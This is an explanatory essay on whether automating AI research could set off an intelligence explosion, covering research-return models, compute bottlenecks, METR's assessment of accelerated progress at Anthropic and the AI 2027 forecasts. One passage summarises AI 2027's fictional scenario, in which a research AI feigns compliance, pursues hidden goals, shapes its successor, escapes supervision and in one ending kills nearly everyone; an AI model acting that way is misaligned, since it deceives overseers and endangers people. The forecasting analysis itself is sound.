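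Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows how small the share was at the start.

### Naam's larger gap

Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.8 times stronger.

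One caveat from Cunningham and colleagues is enough to produce a gap as large as Naam's. The survey covered staff productivity, but research also takes compute, which AI doesn't multiply. When a company spends its money efficiently, the share it spends on an input approximates the elasticity of output to that input. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay has made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If so, making staff four times as productive multiplies research effort by only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. That is 3% per ECI point, and the loop would have to be 5 times stronger. With the top figure from METR's survey, a doubling of productivity, it would have to be nearly 11 times stronger.

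Naam may have made other adjustments. The adjustment for pay is also only approximate, because it treats labour and compute as moderately good substitutes and ignores recent growth in spending on AI researchers. Still, it shows that most of the difference between the two estimates could come from whether we measure the extra productivity of staff or the extra output of the whole research programme. The model requires the second measure, and by that measure 9% is probably too high as an average for the past two years.

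*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) summarises Naam's other reasons: OpenAI's agents still automate only short stretches of research, each gain in capability should speed up research less than the last, and keeping progress accelerating would take exponentially more compute and money. He also saw no sign in September that progress had sped up, but METR's findings at Anthropic two months later weaken that point. Naam still expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with almost any other technology.

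### If AI did all the research

The 9% figure is for AI that mostly assists people. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), asked what would happen once AI could do all the software research by itself. A company whose algorithms became twice as efficient could then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The outcome depends on the return to research, *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. If *r* is greater than 1, doubling the effort more than doubles efficiency, which then more than doubles the effort. They concluded that the limited evidence suggests this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson's 2023 model had a similar software loop that could keep accelerating or fade out, according to the summary in *the ai explosion might never happen*.

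In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, full automation could raise the product of the other two numbers from about 0.6 to 1, because research effort would then grow in proportion to efficiency. They also estimate the return to research at 1, which would put a fully automated company exactly on the threshold. Whether progress would then accelerate or fade depends on fairly small differences in the return to research, which nobody has measured well.

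Eth and Davidson also co-wrote the 22-author paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), with Alan Chan as first author. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. In the paper, "intelligence explosion" means AI compressing years of progress into months or less, which is less extreme than growth to infinity.

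Chan and colleagues take their values of *r* from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research and found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging the underlying figures gives a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01. With AI as the entire workforce, *E* is 1 + 1.40 − 1.01 = 1.39, nearly the same as the value in the fastest column of the table above. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster than today after about 17 months.

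If *r* is 1.2, lower than in the paper's example, and *β* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about two and a half years. Algorithms would also have to become roughly 100,000 times more efficient, compared with about 360 times in the example, so progress would be more likely to hit a limit first. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1, but don't know how much improvement is possible before it does.

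The data are still consistent with an *r* below 1, at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include such values. Compute also grew quickly during the years they studied, and some of the gains they credit to researchers may have come from larger training runs, which would make their estimates of *r* too high. They count researchers by the number of people who published papers in each area, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. Most estimates also leave out progress in post-training, which could make them too low. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas fitted their own model and, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule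 one out, because progress can still accelerate with a fully automated workforce if *λ* is greater than *β*.

Chan and colleagues claim that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They say preliminary evidence suggests this could set off an explosion, but they don't give a date or a probability for one. They agree with Cunningham and colleagues that productivity gains haven't yet reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably getting close. They argue for preparing now as much because of the stakes as because of the odds, and they want governments to require AI companies to report how far they have automated research and how fast their models are improving.

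### Can more AI researchers make up for scarce compute?

These calculations of *r* assume that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles research effort, even if the company gets no additional chips for experiments. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. If expert-level AI needs no more compute to run than today's models, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies now employ.

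How much these researchers could achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula for combining research labour *L* with experimental compute *K* is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Suppose *L* and *K* both start at 1 and only labour increases. When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *K*.

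| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

If *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, is below 1, the two are complements, and scarce compute limits research no matter how many researchers there are. If *σ* is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for scarce compute.

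Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate *σ* in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If researchers and compute are good substitutes, companies should shift towards whichever becomes cheaper. The two inputs looked like substitutes when Whitfill and Wu counted compute in the ordinary way, but like complements when they counted how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the latest models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote, calls these results inconclusive.

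The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms wouldn't help, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion. A company would use the freed compute to train a better model, and would then need bigger experiments to improve on it.

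Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones, and that AI researchers may find ways to make better predictions. AI could also choose lines of research that need less compute, or find improvements by reasoning without experiments.

The history of algorithms supports the sceptics, since Gundlach and colleagues found that most past gains came from methods that work much better in large models than in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. Once efficiency exceeds compute, better algorithms don't increase capability until the company gets more chips.

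Cunningham and colleagues also point out that researchers may have found methods suited to large models because they expected models to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university researchers already do. A company could learn more about this than historical data can show by randomly giving its teams different amounts of labour and compute and measuring each team's progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider this expensive and suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking research managers what they could achieve with twice the staff or twice the compute.

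### Work that AI can't do, or can't hurry

Human judgement would hold research back in much the same way if AI could do only some of the work. Suppose a training method has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that stage's compute by 90% reduces the total by 45%, and even cutting it to zero would only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues expect many "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI can't improve accounts for most of the compute.

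In METR's test of AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, the agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than the gains from spending on human work. A spurt of progress can end this way, so companies can't count on getting much more research just by running the same agents for longer.

AI's judgement about research seems to be improving. According to Anthropic, Claude models released in 2025 did better than human researchers in half of a set of research decisions, and Mythos Preview did better in 64%. But Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, sometimes after days of work. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes Dwarkesh Patel's view that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI recently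 became very good. In both, he argues, persistence can uncover many improvements that people have overlooked. If he is right, AI, which now lacks judgement, will need less of it than human researchers do.

Fast automation could also prevent the remaining tasks from limiting growth. In a 2026 paper, Davidson and three economists find that growth could be explosive even though some tasks are hard to automate, if AI automates research on both software and hardware quickly enough. This is only a possibility, because we have no data on which tasks will stay difficult.

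Some work takes time however many researchers are available. In Chan and colleagues' example, algorithmic efficiency ends up doubling every two weeks, but a large training run can now take three months or more. Its methods would be six doublings out of date by the time it finished. Companies could partly avoid the delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by making training faster. Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity at a finite date unless the time between generations rapidly approaches zero. The equations above don't show this because they assume that every improvement helps researchers immediately.

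### Money for more chips

The models described so far hold compute fixed, but more capable AI also brings in more revenue, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop to their condition, and the total can then exceed 1 even when the software loop is below 1 on its own.

AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, while the best models have gained roughly 15 ECI points a year. If better models caused all of that revenue growth, each point raised revenue by about 7%. If companies spent the extra revenue on training compute, the economic loop would add about 0.07 × 6.5, or 0.5, to the 0.6 from software.

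The sum of 1.1 is too high, because revenue also grows as more customers adopt existing models. The loop is also slow, because data centres and chip factories take years to build. But even if the software loop stays below 1, AI and its supply chain together could still undergo self-sustaining acceleration. That acceleration would be easier to see coming, because it would require rapid growth in revenue and construction.

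### Better at research, but not at everything else

The loop requires only that AI improve at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which makes AI useful in the rest of the economy. Whether algorithmic progress accelerates depends on narrow capability but not on broad capability. If better algorithms add less and less to broad capability, AI's progress in AI research could accelerate while its progress in law or medicine stayed steady.

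A shortage of data could cause such a split. Chan and colleagues expect that from 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. The shortage matters less where a computer can check answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how AI can make new training data by writing many mathematics problems and keeping only those whose answers are verified. AI research has some of this advantage, since an agent can often test within hours whether a change makes training more efficient. Biology depends on experiments that are slower, more expensive and harder to interpret.

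Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. METR's measurements at Anthropic can't distinguish between the two, because the faster improvement was on "well-specified tasks" (METR, quoted in *Iron Makes Iron*, 2026).

A narrow acceleration might spread to other fields. AI used only to raise benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn new skills from a few examples while they work. Such a model wouldn't need a large set of checked answers to learn law or medicine, so the data shortage in those fields would matter much less.

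## METR's measurement of faster progress at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 to measure how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published the findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

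### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. In passages quoted by Zvi, METR says Anthropic gave it information including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in each area, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed staff about 15 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

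The internal models greatly affect the result. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October 2026. Zvi thinks someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have seen a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. The internal models' scores make that view much harder to defend.

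In return for the access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so, and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a defence of the removals by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would also show other companies how to go faster. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend themselves, but they mostly have to trust METR about the causes of the speed-up.

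### Measuring a change of slope

METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. If a company's scores rise steadily, they lie close to a straight line when plotted against time. A lasting change of pace bends the line. The simplest model of a bend is

$$S(t) = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\;t - T)$$

where *S* is the score of the best model at time *t*, and *T* is the date of the bend, here October 2025. Scores rise by *b* points a year before the bend and *b* + *c* points a year after it, so the acceleration is (*b* + *c*)/*b*.

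METR estimated the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the online forum LessWrong, gives the slope of METR's later line as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15.

A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because it has an extra number to adjust, so a better fit alone is not evidence of acceleration. In its own study of whether AI had accelerated, Epoch AI avoided this problem by fitting several curves to part of the data and comparing how well each predicted the rest. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures and attributed this to reasoning models.

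METR's interval is also narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty varies, it got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

With only a few models, a single jump in scores can look like a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Anthropic had earlier fitted a line through its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, equivalent to five months' progress, while the later Opus 4.7 scored one point above it. Mythos models are larger than Opus models, so part of the gain may be a one-off benefit of size. METR's two slopes differ by 14 points a year, and a 5.8-point jump would account for about 40% of that difference over one year.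 dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. That would still be a substantial acceleration, and the newer models in METR's data are evidence against a jump without a faster slope.

The ratio also depends on whether the earlier rate was normal. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got an acceleration of only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Earlier scores that were too low would exaggerate the speed-up. If Anthropic's true earlier rate had been 20 points a year instead of 15, its current rate of 29 would be an acceleration of only about 1.45.

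The index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that messier work may not have sped up as much. OpenAI's figures on its researchers' real requests gave some idea of how agents do on messier work, but Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't released equally detailed, high-quality data. METR also thinks the error could be in the other direction, because growth in AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

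### Was AI the cause?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. If that's right, other improvements must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 15 index points correspond to a tenfold increase in effective compute, so 29 points correspond to an increase of about 85-fold. If training compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, other improvements must have increased effective compute about 26-fold a year instead of threefold. Their contribution would have tripled, from about 7 index points a year to 21.

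This seems like a lot. According to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch published in German translation as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a marked acceleration would be surprising because improvements get harder to find and depend partly on compute. Other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate. But the 26-fold figure probably includes more than better algorithms, since training data chosen to resemble the benchmarks would also raise it.

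METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If so, AI added about 0.7 to the ratio of 1.9, and other causes added about 0.2. METR had no comparable company working without AI, so it relied on ruling out other causes and on staff accounts and Anthropic's records of how research had changed.

One researcher described a plausible mechanism to METR, according to Brinsa. Trying out an idea once took a day or two of programming, so researchers left some experiments undone, and with AI they try far more ideas. But another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speedup came from AI. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. The 80% figure is best read as an informed opinion, much less certain than the finding that scores have been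 rising faster.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas attribute much of the speed-up to spending and other resources. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI, according to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026). A company growing that fast can hire more researchers and buy more compute for experiments, even if its training runs don't grow any faster.

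Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about as fast as research effort. If Anthropic's effort had grown ninefold in a year instead of threefold, efficiency would have grown about ninefold too, which is worth about 7 more index points. That would explain about half of the 14 extra points, even if AI made no one more productive.

Some of this disagreement may be about labels. When Anthropic pays to run thousands of AI agents on its research, it is both spending more and using more AI. An economist adding up inputs could attribute the resulting acceleration to spending, while METR could attribute it to AI. The distinction matters for forecasts because spending can't keep growing tenfold a year for long, whereas better agents could keep increasing the amount of research each dollar buys.

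### Was Anthropic catching up?

A different explanation is that Anthropic made the same advance as OpenAI, about a year later. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (November 2026) points out that scores for the best models across the industry began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. Only OpenAI's models sped up then. Anthropic's rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025, on both the public Epoch index and the AECI.

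Each company therefore sped up once, by about the same factor. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup, so nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's may have had the same cause as OpenAI's, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

OpenAI's recent record supports this argument. Its researchers also use agents heavily, yet its models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal index since August 2025, close to the industry's rate since 2024. If AI assistance alone doubled the pace of progress, we would expect OpenAI's models to have improved faster.

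Unlike its critics, METR saw Anthropic's internal data on reinforcement learning, and it still concluded that AI had become the main cause of the faster progress by October 2026. But its finding about training compute doesn't rule out catching up, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without making its total compute grow faster. Both accounts could be partly right. Reinforcement learning may have caused most of the acceleration in late 2025, which METR's view of that period allows, and AI assistance may have kept progress fast afterwards.

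If Anthropic was mainly catching up, its scores should keep rising at about the new rate, as OpenAI's did after 2024, or rise more slowly. If its agents are the main cause of the faster progress, the rate should increase again as they improve. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, which would support the second explanation, but outsiders can't examine most of its evidence.

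### Why a twelvefold gain in productivity is weak evidence

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects than METR does. In informal Slack polls, they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. The Indian Express notes that this was double the figure they gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives two of its reasons, that people answered with little effort and that one person's improvement isn't the same as the whole company speeding up. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait days for chips to run it. If staff account for a third of research effort, as in the estimate based on pay, even a true twelvefold gain would multiply total effort by only 12^(1/3), or about 2.3. The polls are therefore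 compatible with METR's estimate, but also with many others.

People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 programming tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. Beforehand they had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%.

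The trial tested the AI tools of early 2025, so it doesn't show that AI slows researchers down now. The design no longer worked well when METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. Developers who expected a lot of help from AI were less willing to take part or to submit tasks they might have to do without it, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR (2026) concluded that its new estimate was probably a lower bound on how much AI helps, because the tasks and people most helped by AI were missing. The original trial is still good evidence that self-reports can be badly wrong.

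METR had already objected to Anthropic's use of such reports. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed.

Counts of code are more objective, but they have a similar problem. Anthropic said its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone more than doubled the output of individual researchers. For example, if coding has a weight of one third in a researcher's output, eight times as much code would multiply output by 8^(1/3), or 2. Kwa assumes that each new line is as useful and concise as the old ones, which is doubtful if AI writes longer programs or code that people wouldn't have bothered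 to write. He says others at METR disagree with him.

### The companies' own measures

Anthropic's published estimates rose during the autumn. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* describes a second report, in which METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

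Zvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic published with the model in September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR got its figure of 1.9 by adding newer, unreleased models. The estimates may also keep rising simply because there is now more data after the bend.

The difference between 1.7 and 2 is well within the error of all these estimates, but it matters for Anthropic's safety policy. A 2025 version of the policy defined "dramatic acceleration" as two years of progress in one, measured against the average rate from 2018 to 2024. METR compared the past year with a later baseline than the policy's, March 2024 to October 2025, so the doubling it found doesn't automatically meet that definition. McCandlish said on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including how the company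 stood against its policy.

OpenAI's equivalent threshold was much higher. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities, had two levels for AI self-improvement, "High" and the more severe "Critical". A model reached "High" if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. One way to reach "Critical" was to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. A company whose progress had doubled could therefore meet Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration and still be far from meeting this test for "Critical".

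Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of research and development work that Claude leads. Anthropic reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

A higher share doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. If Claude takes over many routine tasks but researchers still wait for the same training runs, the index will rise much more than the pace of research. Progress can also speed up while people stay in charge. METR's interviewees said most of the acceleration came from AI assisting researchers, not from work it did entirely on its own. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, so errors in the models' ratings could affect the trend.

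In November, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text during pretraining. These are closer to what METR wanted to measure. They don't depend on a choice of benchmarks, and a change in their trend would be easy to see, but they don't separate better methods from bigger runs. Anthropic gave METR historical data on both pretraining efficiency and compute. If Anthropic published even a rough version of this data, other researchers could check how much faster its methods were improving.

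### Faster progress and self-sustaining acceleration

Doubled progress isn't necessarily self-sustaining, because Anthropic was hiring and spending more throughout the period METR studied.

If AI assistance raised Anthropic's yearly gain from 15 index points to 29 and the gain then stayed at 29, the company would make about two years' worth of earlier progress every year, but progress wouldn't accelerate further. If it needed more staff and chips each year just to stay at 29, progress would slow once those stopped growing. With self-sustaining acceleration, the gain would keep rising above 29 even if staff and chips stopped growing. We can't tell which of these will happen from METR's comparison of one slope before October 2025 with another afterwards.

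METR looked for obstacles to further progress and saw no sign of serious ones in the next 12 months, so it concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the possible limits changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its latest view. Anthropic also removed the analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version, so other researchers can't judge how close any of them might be.

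The need for human researchers may be the most important limit on progress. According to McCandlish, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, although staff described early signs of more independent work in some parts of training. Until AI can make those contributions alone, the work that researchers still have to do themselves will increasingly determine how fast progress is.

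## AI 2027 and its authors' later forecasts

After METR's report, the AI Futures Project concluded that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027, the year in which it had set its best-known work, *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published this month-by-month scenario in April 2025. Kokotajlo already had a reputation as a forecaster. In 2021 he had written a blog post about the years up to 2026 that, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, later read like a slightly garbled history of them. OpenAI hired him a year after the post, and he left in 2024 to found the AI Futures Project.

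### From coding agents to superintelligence

The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026, its algorithms improve 50% faster with coding agents than they would without AI. In March 2027 the company has a "superhuman coder", which matches its best programmer, works 30 times as fast and is cheap enough to run in many copies. Its algorithms now improve four times as fast as they would without AI. The gain is much less than thirtyfold because experiments still need scarce compute and people still choose which ones to run.

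In *AI 2027*, AI is also better than any human at choosing experiments by September 2027, and algorithms improve about 50 times as fast. Superintelligence follows around the end of the year. These milestones come within a few months of each other because each system does more of the work of building the next.

OpenBrain's staff gradually lose the ability to supervise this work. The system that takes over the research pretends to comply while pursuing its own goals, and begins to shape its successor to share them. In one of the story's two endings, the company slows down and people keep control. In the other, it races ahead and AI kills nearly everyone.

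Most of the authors considered 2027 or 2028 the single most likely year, but their medians were later because they also allowed for delays of many years. None had a median of 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, according to the AI Futures Project.

### Doubling times that shrink

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the model behind the scenario's dates. Its simpler version started from METR's 80% time horizon, which was then about 15 minutes, and projected when that horizon would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough, but Lifland required 10 years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work.

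Each of them gave about a 40% chance to a constant doubling time and another 40% to one that shrinks. In the shrinking case, the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take a finite time:

$$4.5 + 4.5(0.9) + 4.5(0.9)^2 + \dots = \frac{4.5}{1-0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

If *H*₀ is the starting horizon and *t* is the number of months since the start, the horizon is

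$$H(t) = H_0\left(1-\frac{t}{45}\right)^{-6.6}$$

This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of about 1.15. Counting from April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in January 2029.

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal objected that this curve largely determines the date in advance. The starting horizon and the required horizon should matter a great deal, but they barely change the date. The table shows how many months each combination of the two takes, including one with an absurdly short starting horizon.

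| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Doublings | Constant 4.5 months | Each 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 46 | 206 months | 45 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

In the original model, an AI that could only do tasks that take a human 15 nanoseconds in 2025 would still become a superhuman coder by January 2029. The date depends almost entirely on how long the first doubling takes and how much shorter each later one is. The model assumed that each doubling took exactly 10% less time than the last, with no allowance for error. If each took 5% less, all the doublings together would take at most 90 months, and if each took 15% less, at most 30.

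METR's data didn't show which curve to use. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to the same few points almost equally well. The time horizon became infinite by 2030 on one curve, but was only a few months on the other.

titotal also criticised a second part of the model, which made all progress faster as AI began to help with research. Run backwards, its equation implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

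Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, dropped one of their arguments for shrinking doubling times, and agreed that a graph they had shared did not represent the model well. But they defended the idea of the curve, arguing that someone who can do a 100-year task probably needs few new skills for a 1,000-year task, whereas going from one-day to ten-day tasks may require many. Lifland also said he would give superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 even if doubling times didn't shrink for this reason.

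This reply justifies some shrinkage at very long horizons, but it gives little reason to start it at 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian found that, in the range METR has measured, doublings get harder once tasks take more than half an hour, so any acceleration there has to come from faster improvement in AI.

AI 2027's graph showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. METR's estimate reached four hours about three months later, with Claude Mythos Preview, although by then METR was using a different set of tasks. An earlier comparison with the graph had been misleading. In August 2025, when GPT-5 had managed only 25 minutes, tdko called the gap strong evidence against the model in *tdko's shortform*.

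### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the old model with one that simulates a leading company's research month by month. In the new model, compute and research labour produce better algorithms, which increase effective compute. This increase improves AI's coding ability and research taste, and both speed up the next round of research.

The simulation has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. The model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) requires. An AC makes experiments faster to set up, but people still decide which ones are worth running.

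The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose research taste matches the best human's. Researchers with better taste learn more from the same chips. Lifland's median estimate was that a top researcher's experiments are worth 3.7 times as much as a median researcher's, and he raised it to 4 times in August 2026, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The length of this stage depends on how good the AC's taste already is and how quickly taste improves.

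In the third stage, AI does all the research. Progress can accelerate without more compute if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Under Lifland's median estimates, taste improves too slowly for this, and each doubling of AI's contribution takes 20% longer than the last. But doublings get shorter in 38% of his simulations. The company's compute also keeps growing, so superintelligence can arrive fairly soon even when improving taste alone wouldn't accelerate progress. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an AC within a year and a 60% chance within three years.

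The new model predicted a superhuman coder much later than the old one did. With Lifland's median estimates and shrinking doubling times, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one December 2031. With constant doubling times, the old model gave September 2028, so the project describes the shift as three to five years.

About two years of the five-year difference, the largest part, came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model had assumed that if AI permanently doubled research productivity, software would improve twice as fast forever, which ignores that ideas tend to get harder to find. It also contained a bug that made AI's help grow too quickly. titotal had therefore been right to distrust this part of the model. Another year came from counting the compute that experiments need, another from expecting slower growth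 in compute and staff, and the last from new estimates of other quantities, mainly how time horizons grow.

The forecast still depended on the choice of curve. Replacing shrinking doubling times with constant ones, with Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, moved his date for an AC from 2029 to 2034. With a constant doubling time of four months, in line with the recent trend, the date was 2030.

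### New ways to date an Automated Coder

The first revision of 2026, in April, moved the forecast dates earlier again. The AI Futures Project switched to METR's new set of tasks, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, while Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he required for an AC from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was not based on direct measurement, since nobody knows what horizon would let a company do without programmers.

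In August the project added two methods that depend less on time horizons. The one it prefers uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now *U*, its excess doubles every *D* months, and an AC corresponds to an uplift of *U*\*, the wait is

$$D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{U^{*}-1}{U-1}\right) \text{ months}$$

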